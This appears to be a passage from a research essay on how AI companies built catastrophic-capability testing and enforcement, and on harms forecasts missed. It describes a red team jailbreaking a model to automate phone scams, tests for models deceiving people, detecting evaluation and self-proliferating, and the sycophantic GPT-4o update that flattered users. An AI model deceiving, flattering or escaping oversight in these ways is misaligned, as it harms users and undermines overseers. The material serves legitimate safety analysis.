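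This moved responsibility for persuasion risk from the forecasters to the enforcement teams. OpenAI said that it would keep studying how persuasive its models were, but the framework no longer required it to measure this before every major release or to hold back a model that was too persuasive. The change is defensible if propaganda does its damage gradually and investigators can catch up. It would be harder to defend if a new model were suddenly far more persuasive than the last, because investigations begin only after someone has tried to use the model for propaganda.

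For the dangers that remained, the framework connects testing to enforcement. OpenAI first describes how a severe harm could happen and sets a capability threshold. It then tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Staff report the results to a Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. A model that crosses the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that crosses the "Critical" threshold must also have them during development.

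Many of the safeguards on OpenAI's list resemble those used by social networks, including classifiers that flag dangerous requests, human review, identity checks, bans, and referrals to the police. The company proposes to judge its safeguards partly by their record, such as how many jailbreaks its monitoring has found and how quickly staff have responded. This record would not include jailbreaks that the monitoring missed.

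In a footnote, OpenAI calls past deployments "an important source of information about existing risks", but adds that new risks may require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". The company had considered the central weakness of a reactive approach and made an exception for new risks.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI's organisation chart no longer matched Madry's description. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness, who would work within Safety Systems. OpenAI had moved Madry to another job in mid-2024. Two executives then oversaw the work, but one had since left and the other had moved to run recruiting.

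The new head would develop threat models, run capability tests and help decide when a model needed more protection. OpenAI asked for experience in large technical systems, security, risk analysis or safety governance, and SiliconANGLE does not mention content moderation. The capability testers had joined the organisation that Madry said dealt with abuse, but their job was still distinct and called for different experience.

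### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the strength of the company's protections to what its models can do. The policy's stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and make its weights, the numbers a model consists of, harder to steal. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with these protections.

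The decision followed a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), quoting Anthropic's system card, reports that participants with Claude produced plans 2.53 times as good as those of participants with only the internet. Expert testers also said that the model behaved differently from any they had tried and considerably increased the risk at certain steps. Making a good plan is much easier than making a working weapon, and Anthropic said only that the result was close enough that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, not that Opus 4 was definitely dangerous.

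Anthropic described the measures as "precautionary and provisional", according to a comment under *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter found it hard to see the difference between a model that had reached the threshold and one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had. In practice, the difference is that Anthropic acted without waiting for a clear result. Anthropic reasoned that tests take longer to interpret as models approach a threshold and that turning protections on early gives staff a chance to improve them, according to Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of the announcement.

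Anthropic had also begun preparing ASL-3 protections before it had a model that needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but that the company expected that a model released soon might. Anthropic later activated the protections because a test was inconclusive.

Much of that system is enforcement. Anthropic describes classifiers that block dangerous uses as they happen, more powerful classifiers that search for jailbreaks afterwards, and exemptions for some users. The Safeguards team, which includes people who work on policy, enforcement, engineering and threat intelligence, became responsible for blocking help with weapons. In a recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the team's new head wrote that its classifiers checked every turn of every conversation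 with Opus.

The head described this as a hard problem because the line between harmless and dangerous content is thin. A biology student and a would-be terrorist may ask the same question, and legitimate security work can look exactly like an attack. The team therefore considers the request and the answer together with signals from the user's account, which platforms have long used in this way. But a team can do enforcement without employing mainly former moderators. The post advertised for machine-learning experts, who needed no particular experience in safety, and the head had come from Google DeepMind.

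Some readers of the post doubted that the job was the best use of talented people. One argued that filters on Anthropic's service prevent only a small part of the danger, because attackers can use another company's model, an open-weight model, or a stolen one. The head of Safeguards replied that good protections at one company put pressure on other companies, and that Anthropic's work had influenced the head's own work at Google DeepMind.

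Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reported that until May 2025, AI companies had argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. After that, several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, said that their best models might be able to help extremists make biological weapons, but that safeguards prevented this. OpenAI made this change in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks.

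Capability tests had therefore made enforcement much more important. As long as a model could not help with a weapon, a weak filter did little harm. Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence for their filters, though not a complete argument that their models were safe. He was more sceptical about Anthropic's protection against theft of its model weights, because its standard did not cover theft by many company insiders. Classifiers on Anthropic's service would not stop someone who had taken the weights.

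### Where the division breaks down

Both companies have used capability tests to help decide when a model needs stronger protection, and enforcement has provided much of that protection. Some of the evidence does not fit this simple account.

Anthropic lists uplift testing for CBRN weapons in its description of the Safeguards team's work, and says it carries out these tests with governments and private companies. The description uses "we" throughout, so it is unclear whether Safeguards staff run the tests or rely on colleagues who do. But by 2025 the team was publicly presenting threat models and uplift as part of its approach.

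According to the same account, Anthropic found in a pre-launch evaluation that a tool for letting Claude operate a computer could help people produce and distribute more spam. Staff then built new ways to detect this and gave themselves the option of switching the tool off for suspicious accounts. They anticipated the misuse, but spam was an old problem, and people who had spent years fighting it would naturally think to check for it. The case resembles the platform teams' record of foreseeing familiar abuse by new means, and is weaker evidence about whether those teams would have thought of testing for biological weapons.

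The testers also influenced enforcement. Almost two years before ASL-3 made classifier filters a condition of releasing Opus 4, Anthropic's biology project showed that such filters could block chains of dangerous information. Hashes of known abuse images, account bans and the investigation of suspicious users came from the platforms, but these were not a complete system. A classifier that had to recognise the dangerous parts of biology also needed advice from people who knew the subject.

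## Did companies with large platform-safety departments test for catastrophic capabilities?

Meta, Google and Microsoft all had people working on online abuse long before they released chatbots. Meta had Facebook's reviewers and rule-writers, Google had to police YouTube, and Microsoft had built the image-matching tool PhotoDNA. These companies should have been among the first to test for catastrophic capabilities if this experience led naturally to such tests, and late if it made them hard to imagine.

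Neither prediction fits the evidence very well. Meta reported testing for weapons-related capabilities in July 2023, only four months after OpenAI did, but said almost nothing about the tests. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, led one of the papers that defined capability testing, and none of its authors came from Google's trust-and-safety department. Microsoft's testers came from computer security.

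### Meta's first weapons tests

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on the language model Meta released that July, sorts risky requests into three groups: crimes such as terrorism and human trafficking; hateful and harmful activities such as defamation and self-harm; and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. Most of these resemble the categories in platform content policies. More than 350 people tried to make the model misbehave, including specialists in election fraud, social media misinformation, cybersecurity and civil rights. Meta's list of their fields does not include biology or chemistry.

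Meta tested whether Llama 2 could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The company described the tests in a single sentence, in which it called the findings "marginal" and said it had mitigated them. It did not name the testers or explain what they had tried.

The paper is much more informative about rule-breaking. Meta counted how many prompts an expert could write in an hour that got one version of the model to give a forbidden answer. The number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. This count is a useful measure of how well a model follows a policy, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model's answers are.

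Meta's researchers understood the limits of waiting for abuse, writing that it was "insufficient to identify risks solely via *ex post facto* usage and analysis". They also had a practical reason to look for risks before release, because anyone could download Llama 2 and run it where Meta could neither see the conversations nor ban the user. But they acknowledged that the developers of other language models had already done this sort of red teaming, and OpenAI had by then published its weapons tests on GPT-4. Llama 2 is therefore poor evidence that a platform company would have thought of testing for weapons capabilities on its own.

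### The Llama 3 uplift study

A year later Meta ran a much more serious test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a study in which teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The rest could also use Llama 3, which Meta had connected to web search, tools for running code and hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

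Each plan had to cover acquiring the chemical or biological agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored every stage on criteria such as scientific accuracy, detail and the chance of avoiding detection. They used a Delphi process to reduce individual bias. In this process, experts typically score independently, see a summary of the group's views and then revise their scores.

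The teams with Llama 3 did not do significantly better, either overall or when the researchers looked separately at the two model sizes or the two types of weapon. Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

The design had several strengths. It compared the model with the internet, which some early studies did not do, and the ready-made library gave the Llama teams an extra advantage that still made no significant difference. Meta also ran a preliminary study to check that its sample would be large enough, but it did not publish the number of participants, so readers cannot judge how big an effect the study might have missed.

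The paper does report the number of participants in a separate hacking study, which had 62 volunteers from inside Meta, half of them experts and half novices. They attempted one challenge using the internet, then another of similar difficulty using the internet and Llama 3. Neither group did significantly better with Llama 3. Because everyone used Llama 3 second, practice could have exaggerated its benefit, or tiredness could have hidden it.

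Meta's results were typical for the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the early biological studies, including one by OpenAI and one by the RAND Corporation with 45 participants. It found that none of the studies comparing access to a model against access to the internet had detected a significant increase in risk. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) criticises some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's assessments for relying on experts' qualitative judgements without a control group. By that standard, Meta's study was one of the more careful ones.

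*Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, raised the more serious objection that Meta had tested a "locked-down version" of a model it was going to give away. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, so testing the version that still refuses may underestimate what an attacker could get from the model. The group was campaigning for mandatory safety standards, but its point about downloadable models is sound.

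### Who tested Llama 3?

Platform-safety specialists helped test Llama 3 before its release. The red team included experts in "integrity", Meta's usual name for this work, and content specialists who knew the problems of particular countries. Child-safety experts ran their own sessions. Meta's *How AI research and a culture of sharing shaped Llama 3.1* (August 2024) mentioned an "AI trust and safety team" and gave Llama Guard 3 as an example of its work. Llama Guard 3 is a classifier that checks requests and answers against a list of hazards. Most of these would be familiar to a social network's moderators, but the list also includes "indiscriminate weapons".

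Meta said it designed the weapons study with experts in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but it did not say which of its own departments was in charge. According to Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), experts from outside the company assisted, and the threat models were consistent with earlier research on other companies' models.

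### Meta's thresholds, and a new team

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Meta and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to identify levels of risk they would consider intolerable. Meta (2025) cited this promise when it published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) pointed out that Meta had not released the document entirely by choice. The promise is a less convincing explanation for the Llama 3 study, which appeared only two months after the summit and must have taken some time to prepare.

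Meta's framework started with catastrophic outcomes and worked backwards to the steps that could cause them. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of the attack scenarios in the framework and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. If the model gave significant uplift but did not uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. The framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta admitted that the science was not yet good enough to define uplift numerically, so senior managers would make the final judgement.

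Meta copied other companies, but it may also have influenced OpenAI. Meta's framework covered only risks that met four criteria. Two months later, OpenAI adopted five criteria, four of which were nearly the same as Meta's. OpenAI may have borrowed these four from Meta, or both companies may have taken them from discussions across the industry.

By 2026 Meta had a new organisation for this work. In April it launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a unit it had created the year before and spent billions of dollars to staff and equip (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists the unit's preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team among its authors, as well as an AI security team.

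These testers found that Muse Spark substantially outperformed human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. They could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack if Meta released it without safeguards. They rated it "high risk" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. The safeguards included refusals, measures to deter persistent misuse, and analysis of users' activity over long periods.

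Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk made the main decisions about the thresholds, after consulting legal, policy, risk and compliance staff. The company still evaluated ordinary content safety separately, but gave no figures for it. It published detailed results only for its tests of catastrophic capabilities, and other AI laboratories were also publishing results of that kind.

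Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to the 2025 document, added the risk of losing control of an AI system. It also said that testers would typically assess a model before Meta applied its safeguards, which partly answers the Center for AI Policy's objection. Testers did not consider what an attacker could do by retraining Muse Spark, because this time users could not download the model.

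In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) added cybersecurity to the areas where Meta could not rule out high risk before safeguards were applied. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench test on its first attempt, up from 65.4% for the earlier version.

Much of this expertise was new to Meta. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes how Meta's scientists used a testing framework built by the university and Scale AI, the company that Alexandr Wang ran before he became Meta's Chief AI Officer. Meta's practice in 2026 is good evidence of what a rich company can assemble in a year, but weak evidence of what Facebook's old safety teams would have built.

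### Google's two safety traditions

Google is a better comparison in one respect, because it had both a trust-and-safety department and a laboratory with its own safety researchers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) has 21 authors. Ten were at Google DeepMind, four were at OpenAI, Anthropic or the Alignment Research Center, and seven were at universities and policy institutes. None listed Google's trust-and-safety department or YouTube as an affiliation.

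These affiliations show only where people worked in 2023, and some of the authors may have dealt with online abuse earlier in their careers. But the paper's argument doesn't depend on a history of abuse. Shevlane and colleagues observed that developers already tested models for bias, toxicity, truthfulness and the copying of copyrighted text, yet very few tests looked for a risk of extreme harm. They proposed nine abilities to look for:

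- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating people
- planning political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- making long-term plans
- developing other AI systems
- understanding its own situation, including whether it is being tested
- escaping and spreading to other computers

They suggested that developers interpret the results by treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, supposing someone misused it or the model itself had harmful aims. Developers do not need to wait for evidence that anyone has tried to cause such harm.

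Shevlane and colleagues also proposed when to test. Developers would test smaller models for early warnings before training a larger one, test again at intervals during training, and delay or pause the training if the results were worrying enough. They would then release the model gradually and keep monitoring it, since nobody can foresee everything users will do, and design new tests around what they saw. Much of this later evidence is the kind that trust-and-safety teams collect, so the proposal depends on their work, though it starts with tests before release.

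Google applied many of these ideas when it tested its Gemini models. *Gemini*, a technical report that Google published in December 2023 and later revised, cites Shevlane and colleagues as the basis for its dangerous capability tests. For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, specialists judged whether the model's answers to 50 adversarial questions in each area were accurate and whether a non-expert could act on them. For chemical risks, Google used more than 360 questions with fixed answers and scored the model's responses without human raters.

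Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm. The tests behind this conclusion had no control group, so they did not measure uplift. Google also tested the models for hacking, persuasion and self-proliferation. The models could solve some entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with longer ones.

According to the report, child-safety experts from the trust-and-safety department wrote hostile prompts and judged Gemini's answers. Experienced content moderators also helped find difficult images and write questions about them. Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team assessed the models' wider effects, and an internal council reviewed its work.

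The two kinds of test also followed different schedules. Google ran its content-policy tests on every version that was going into a product. It ran the dangerous capability tests on versions with greater or new abilities, whether or not users had caused any trouble. Google's content policy already prohibited instructions for making weapons, and the capability tests also assessed whether such instructions would be useful.

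Google published its first thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Staff worked out the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defined the minimum abilities it would need to do so. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of these levels. However, its test scores for helping with cyberattacks had risen significantly, so Google began testing more often and sped up work on protections without waiting for the model to cross the threshold or for anyone to misuse it.

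### Microsoft's attackers

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to look for security flaws and for ways to fool machine-learning systems, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). In 2021 the team still worked mainly on the security of applications. As Microsoft released more generative AI, the team spent more time on harmful content, and by October 2024 it had tested over 100 products.

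Security testers are used to thinking about attacks that have not happened. For each operation, the team identifies the system, the person it will imitate, the techniques that person might use, the weakness that makes the attack possible and the damage that could follow. The team recommends starting with the damage and working backwards. Google's internal red team took a similar approach to Gemini, starting with an imaginary adversary's abilities, motives and goals. Both companies could therefore draw on a tradition of anticipating attacks that owed little to content moderation or AI alignment research.

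The Microsoft team, though, mostly anticipated harm that people were likely to encounter in the real world. In one operation it jailbroke a language model, gave it advice on persuasion and connected it to software that could speak and listen, to show how someone could automate a telephone scam. Other testers posed as distressed users to see how a chatbot would respond. The team also found an outdated component in a video application that could have let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal systems.

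The scam test is a good example of looking ahead. The team argued that standard benchmarks measure harms people already understand, whereas a more capable model may create new ones. But the test showed a new way to commit fraud, which was an old problem. Facebook's staff had shown the same kind of foresight when they prepared for deepfakes.

The team thought that larger models might know enough about CBRN weapons to be dangerous, but that a small model with rudimentary knowledge might not need testing. It said that only specialists could accurately judge answers in fields such as medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN, and that it had brought in experts for several operations when it could not evaluate the content itself. In January 2025 it still listed how to test for persuasion, deception and self-replication as an open question, more than two years after the Alignment Research Center had tried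 to test GPT-4 for self-replication.

People at Microsoft may still have been working on the problem. The red team tested finished products as well as models, and many of those products used models that OpenAI had already tested. One month later, the company published thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). According to its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft tracks whether a model could significantly increase someone's ability to develop a CBRN weapon or plan a highly destructive cyberattack, and whether it could complete expert-level tasks by itself.

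Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also includes harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025. Meta has at least as much experience of political manipulation as Microsoft or Google, but harmful manipulation is not among the three areas in its 2026 framework. Long experience with online abuse therefore may not explain why the other two companies included it.

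### The dates compared

The table below compares the five companies. Most dates are publication dates, so a company may have run private tests earlier. The uplift column includes rough comparisons as well as controlled studies.

| Company | First weapons-related test | First uplift study | First published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From August 2022, on GPT-4 | Rough comparison with search engines by March 2023; controlled study in January 2024 | December 2023 |
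| Anthropic | Reported in 2023, after six months of work with biosecurity experts | By May 2025, for Claude Opus 4 | September 2023 |
| Google | *Gemini*, December 2023 or its later revision | None in the Gemini report | May 2024 |
| Meta | *Llama 2*, July 2023 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, July 2024 | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | By January 2025, if its expert reviews included CBRN content | None in the red team's 2025 paper | February 2025 |

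OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds earlier than the companies with large platform-safety departments, and more than a year earlier than Meta and Microsoft. The other columns show a less clear pattern. Meta reported a weapons test before Google did, even though Google DeepMind's researchers had published the better account of why such tests mattered. Meta also completed a controlled uplift study while Google was still relying on experts to grade answers. Having a large platform-safety department evidently did not prevent a company from testing for catastrophic capabilities.

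### Why three companies cannot settle it

These companies shared ideas as they developed their methods, and each could reuse tests that others had published. OpenAI and Anthropic staff helped write the extreme-risks paper, and Google's first framework linked to OpenAI's preparedness page. The next version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), acknowledged that a "broader conversation" about such frameworks had informed it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) described an emerging consensus among the industry group's members on when a model's biological abilities should require more protection.

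Governments were also pressing all of these companies, including through the Seoul commitments. Google chose its outside testers for Gemini partly for their expertise in subjects named in an American executive order, the Bletchley Declaration that governments signed at a summit in Britain, and the companies' 2023 promises to the White House. We cannot tell which tests Google would have commissioned without that pressure.

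The companies' models also differed in strength. A company has less reason to test whether its model could help someone build weapons if that model is far behind the best ones, and Meta's 2025 framework applied only to models that could match or exceed the most advanced models. A company might therefore have set a threshold late because its model was weaker rather than because its safety team was less imaginative.

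Companies without a social network have also adopted such policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, and the chipmaker Nvidia. Because so many companies copy one another, the number that adopted the tests is little evidence of where the idea came from.

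Comparing DeepMind's researchers with the trust-and-safety department within Google avoids some of these problems, because both groups worked on the same models under the same political pressure. DeepMind's researchers led the work on extreme risks, while the trust-and-safety department supplied expertise on child abuse. But people in a large company often leave a problem to colleagues who are already working on it, so the comparison doesn't show what Google's trust-and-safety staff would have done without DeepMind.

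## Which harms did forecasts miss, and which did they foresee?

OpenAI was already researching the malicious use of AI in 2018, so by the end of 2026 there were about eight years of forecasts to compare with events. The forecasters predicted hacking well, but were worse at predicting harm to people who were simply talking to a chatbot. Nobody can yet judge how accurate their warnings about biological weapons were.

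Some harms surprised everyone, but more often somebody had expected the harm and the company either had no test for it or saw the signs and did not act.

### Expecting propaganda and finding spam

In its early forecasts, OpenAI focused particularly on influence operations, and it worked with outside experts to show how propagandists might use a language model. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned* that by March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of outputs to hinder propagandists, but the cap had made little difference.

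Anyone who had worked on a social network would have expected adverts for dubious pills. OpenAI partly expected them, since it had named spam as a forbidden use when it opened its API in 2020, but it prepared mainly for more alarming harms. The racist role-play was probably harder to foresee. Platforms had dealt with racist posts for years, but a social network does not improvise the other character's lines for as long as the user wants.

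Published tests did not help much. OpenAI complained that some academic benchmarks were too narrow, covering only topics such as gender bias about occupations, while others lumped everything together as "toxicity". Many used prompts that real users would never type. The company also admitted that it had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project. A platform veteran might well have objected, because platform staff assume from the start that strangers will use the product.

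People did use AI for propaganda, as forecast. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, including covert influence operations. The 2022 figures may also have understated propaganda, because competent propagandists are harder to detect than people selling dubious medical products.

### Abuse images from models that anyone can download

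In 2024 Willner complained that, amid all the discussion of biological risk, people had "missed the boat a little bit" on child abuse images generated by open-source models. He added that this problem should not have been controversial, since nearly everyone agrees such abuse is wrong.

His complaint was about what regulators focused on. It does not show that biology tests at AI companies took money or staff away from child safety. Showing that would require evidence about budgets. The child-safety workers in Kelley and colleagues' workshops did say their resources stayed flat while reports rose, but that could have happened without any biology tests.

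Trust-and-safety experience helped greatly in recognising the harm of AI-generated child sexual abuse images, but much less in stopping it. Image matching does not catch newly generated pictures, and a developer cannot ban someone who is running a downloaded model at home. Action would have been useful before the models were released, but companies made their child-safety commitments in April 2024, after people had already been making the images for at least a year.

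### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI had added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score that the model's answers receive during training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the part of the score that kept flattery in check.

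The update then did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experts who chatted with it said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and the company's written principles for its models discouraged it, but the release process did not include a test for it. The process also did not draw on the work of other OpenAI researchers who were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI had to weigh the good test results and user response against a few experts' unease, and it decided to release the update.

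The update went out to everyone by Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and staff changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation that night. On Monday they began restoring the version from before the update.

According to OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". The company also checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither kind of test would have caught a model that was too nice to well-meaning people. Trust-and-safety staff might have missed it too, because they look for people breaking rules, and these users broke none and were often pleased with the responses. People who had worked on social media feeds would perhaps have been more suspicious of training on thumbs-up ratings, because they had seen the effects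 of software that learns to give users whatever they respond to.

OpenAI caught the problem by watching the model in use. This is fairly good evidence for iterative deployment, since the fault showed up within three days and OpenAI could reverse it in about a day. Some users may have acted on bad advice in the meantime, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

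### Self-harm

Lawsuits allege that chatbots have caused much worse harms than flattery. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to kill herself (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

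In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) reviewed the court filings and found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, had settled cases without a verdict. The claims in these suits therefore remain allegations and don't establish that a chatbot caused anyone's death, and any one death is likely to have several causes.

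Companies had prepared for self-harm, a subject that platform experience had covered well. By the mid-2010s, Facebook was referring users' suicide threats to specialist reviewers. OpenAI had a self-harm classifier by March 2022, and before releasing GPT-4 it wrote prompts to test whether the model would give self-harm advice.

Early tests had not covered the way the harm is now said to happen. They mostly judged one answer at a time, much as a moderator usually judges one post, whereas the lawsuits concern long conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a message may look harmless alone while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something more worrying. By then the company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts, introduced parental controls, and planned a feature that would let adults name someone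 for OpenAI to notify. It took most of these steps after people had begun to blame chatbots for deaths.

The platforms' own history also gave warning. On 14 October 2026 eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, observed that many of their claims resembled those Meta had settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. The eight suits shared lawyers and contained long identical passages, so they are closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones. Still, the subject would have been familiar to anyone who had debated teenagers' use of Instagram in the 2010s.

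The catastrophic-risk frameworks missed these deaths by design, because they covered only harms above a very high threshold. A forecaster told to look for pandemics did not fail by overlooking one suicide. If anyone failed, it was whoever was responsible for harms below that threshold, which the tests that could stop a release did not fully cover in 2025.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two family members at home and then five children and an educator at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

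O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president writing to the Canadian government about the case, said that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen staff debated whether to tell the police, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Mother Jones (2026) reported that company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's standard of a "credible and imminent" risk. The company banned the account and did not contact the police.

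Each step came directly from platform practice. The standard for calling the police also resembled Facebook's old test for a credible threat, which counted details such as the time and the target. After the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. This suggests that a lack of these details had previously counted against calling the police.

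Such a rule makes more sense on a social network. If Facebook's reviewers misjudged a public threat, the person threatened or a classmate might still see it and call the police. Hardly anyone outside the company can see a ChatGPT conversation, as Mother Jones pointed out, so other people are less likely to notice a mistake there. The company used trust-and-safety experience to catch the attacker, but it also drew on that experience for a threshold that may have been too high for a private conversation.

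OpenAI had started to revise its criteria with outside experts several months before O'Leary's letter of 26 February, and it said that it would have referred the account to the police under the new criteria. It may therefore have had better criteria before the attack but not rechecked old cases against them. Van Rootselaar also got around the ban by using a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released the attacker's name.

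It is hard to know whether a call to the police would have saved anyone. Officers had already been to the family's home in 2023, after Van Rootselaar started a fire. At one point they also confiscated guns, which were later returned and were not used in the attack. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the inquest will examine the role of AI along with mental health services, the source of the weapons and possible failures by the state.

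A lower threshold for reporting users to the police would also harm people, because some police visits prompted by false reports would go badly. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms". Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users, or about 800 people, were planning violence. If OpenAI's reviewers found all of them but also wrongly reported one in 10,000 other users, the police would receive about 80,000 false reports, or 100 for each real one.

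The courts have not settled the matter. The victims' families sued, claiming that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). British Columbia filed its own suit in California in September (Jamaica Observer, *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*, 2026). OpenAI wants the families' cases moved to Canada because the witnesses and much of the evidence about what caused the attack are there (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). Altman has apologised to the town.

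Most of this argument concerns what OpenAI did with the account, but ChatGPT's replies to the attacker may matter as much. paNOW's *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes an allegation that its replies vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If that is accurate, OpenAI's safeguards failed before any reviewer saw the case.

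An earlier shooting, at Florida State University in April 2025, provides better evidence of such a failure. According to the suspect's chat logs, which a local television station obtained, ChatGPT answered a practical question about his shotgun about three minutes before the first shot. He had also asked what happens legally to school shooters and when the student union would be busiest. Someone could ask each of these questions innocently, but a person reading them together would have been alarmed. OpenAI identified the account only after the attack.

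Neither shooting required a new capability. A dangerous capability evaluation would have been of little use, because the relevant information is easy to find and a test would probably have shown almost no uplift. Several threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that part of the danger is a confiding conversation that gives an unstable person both a plan and encouragement. Most spoke anonymously, and the cases they described are confidential, so their impression is hard to check. Still, it suggests that comparing a chatbot with a search engine only on the information each provides could miss an important part of the danger.

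### Hacking

The forecasts about hacking have been the most accurate. OpenAI's testers found in 2022 and 2023 that GPT-4 was poor at building attacks, but the company later tracked cybersecurity as one of its most serious risks. Anthropic had measured rapid change by March 2025, and its *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes 2024 as the year its models went "zero to one" at hacking.

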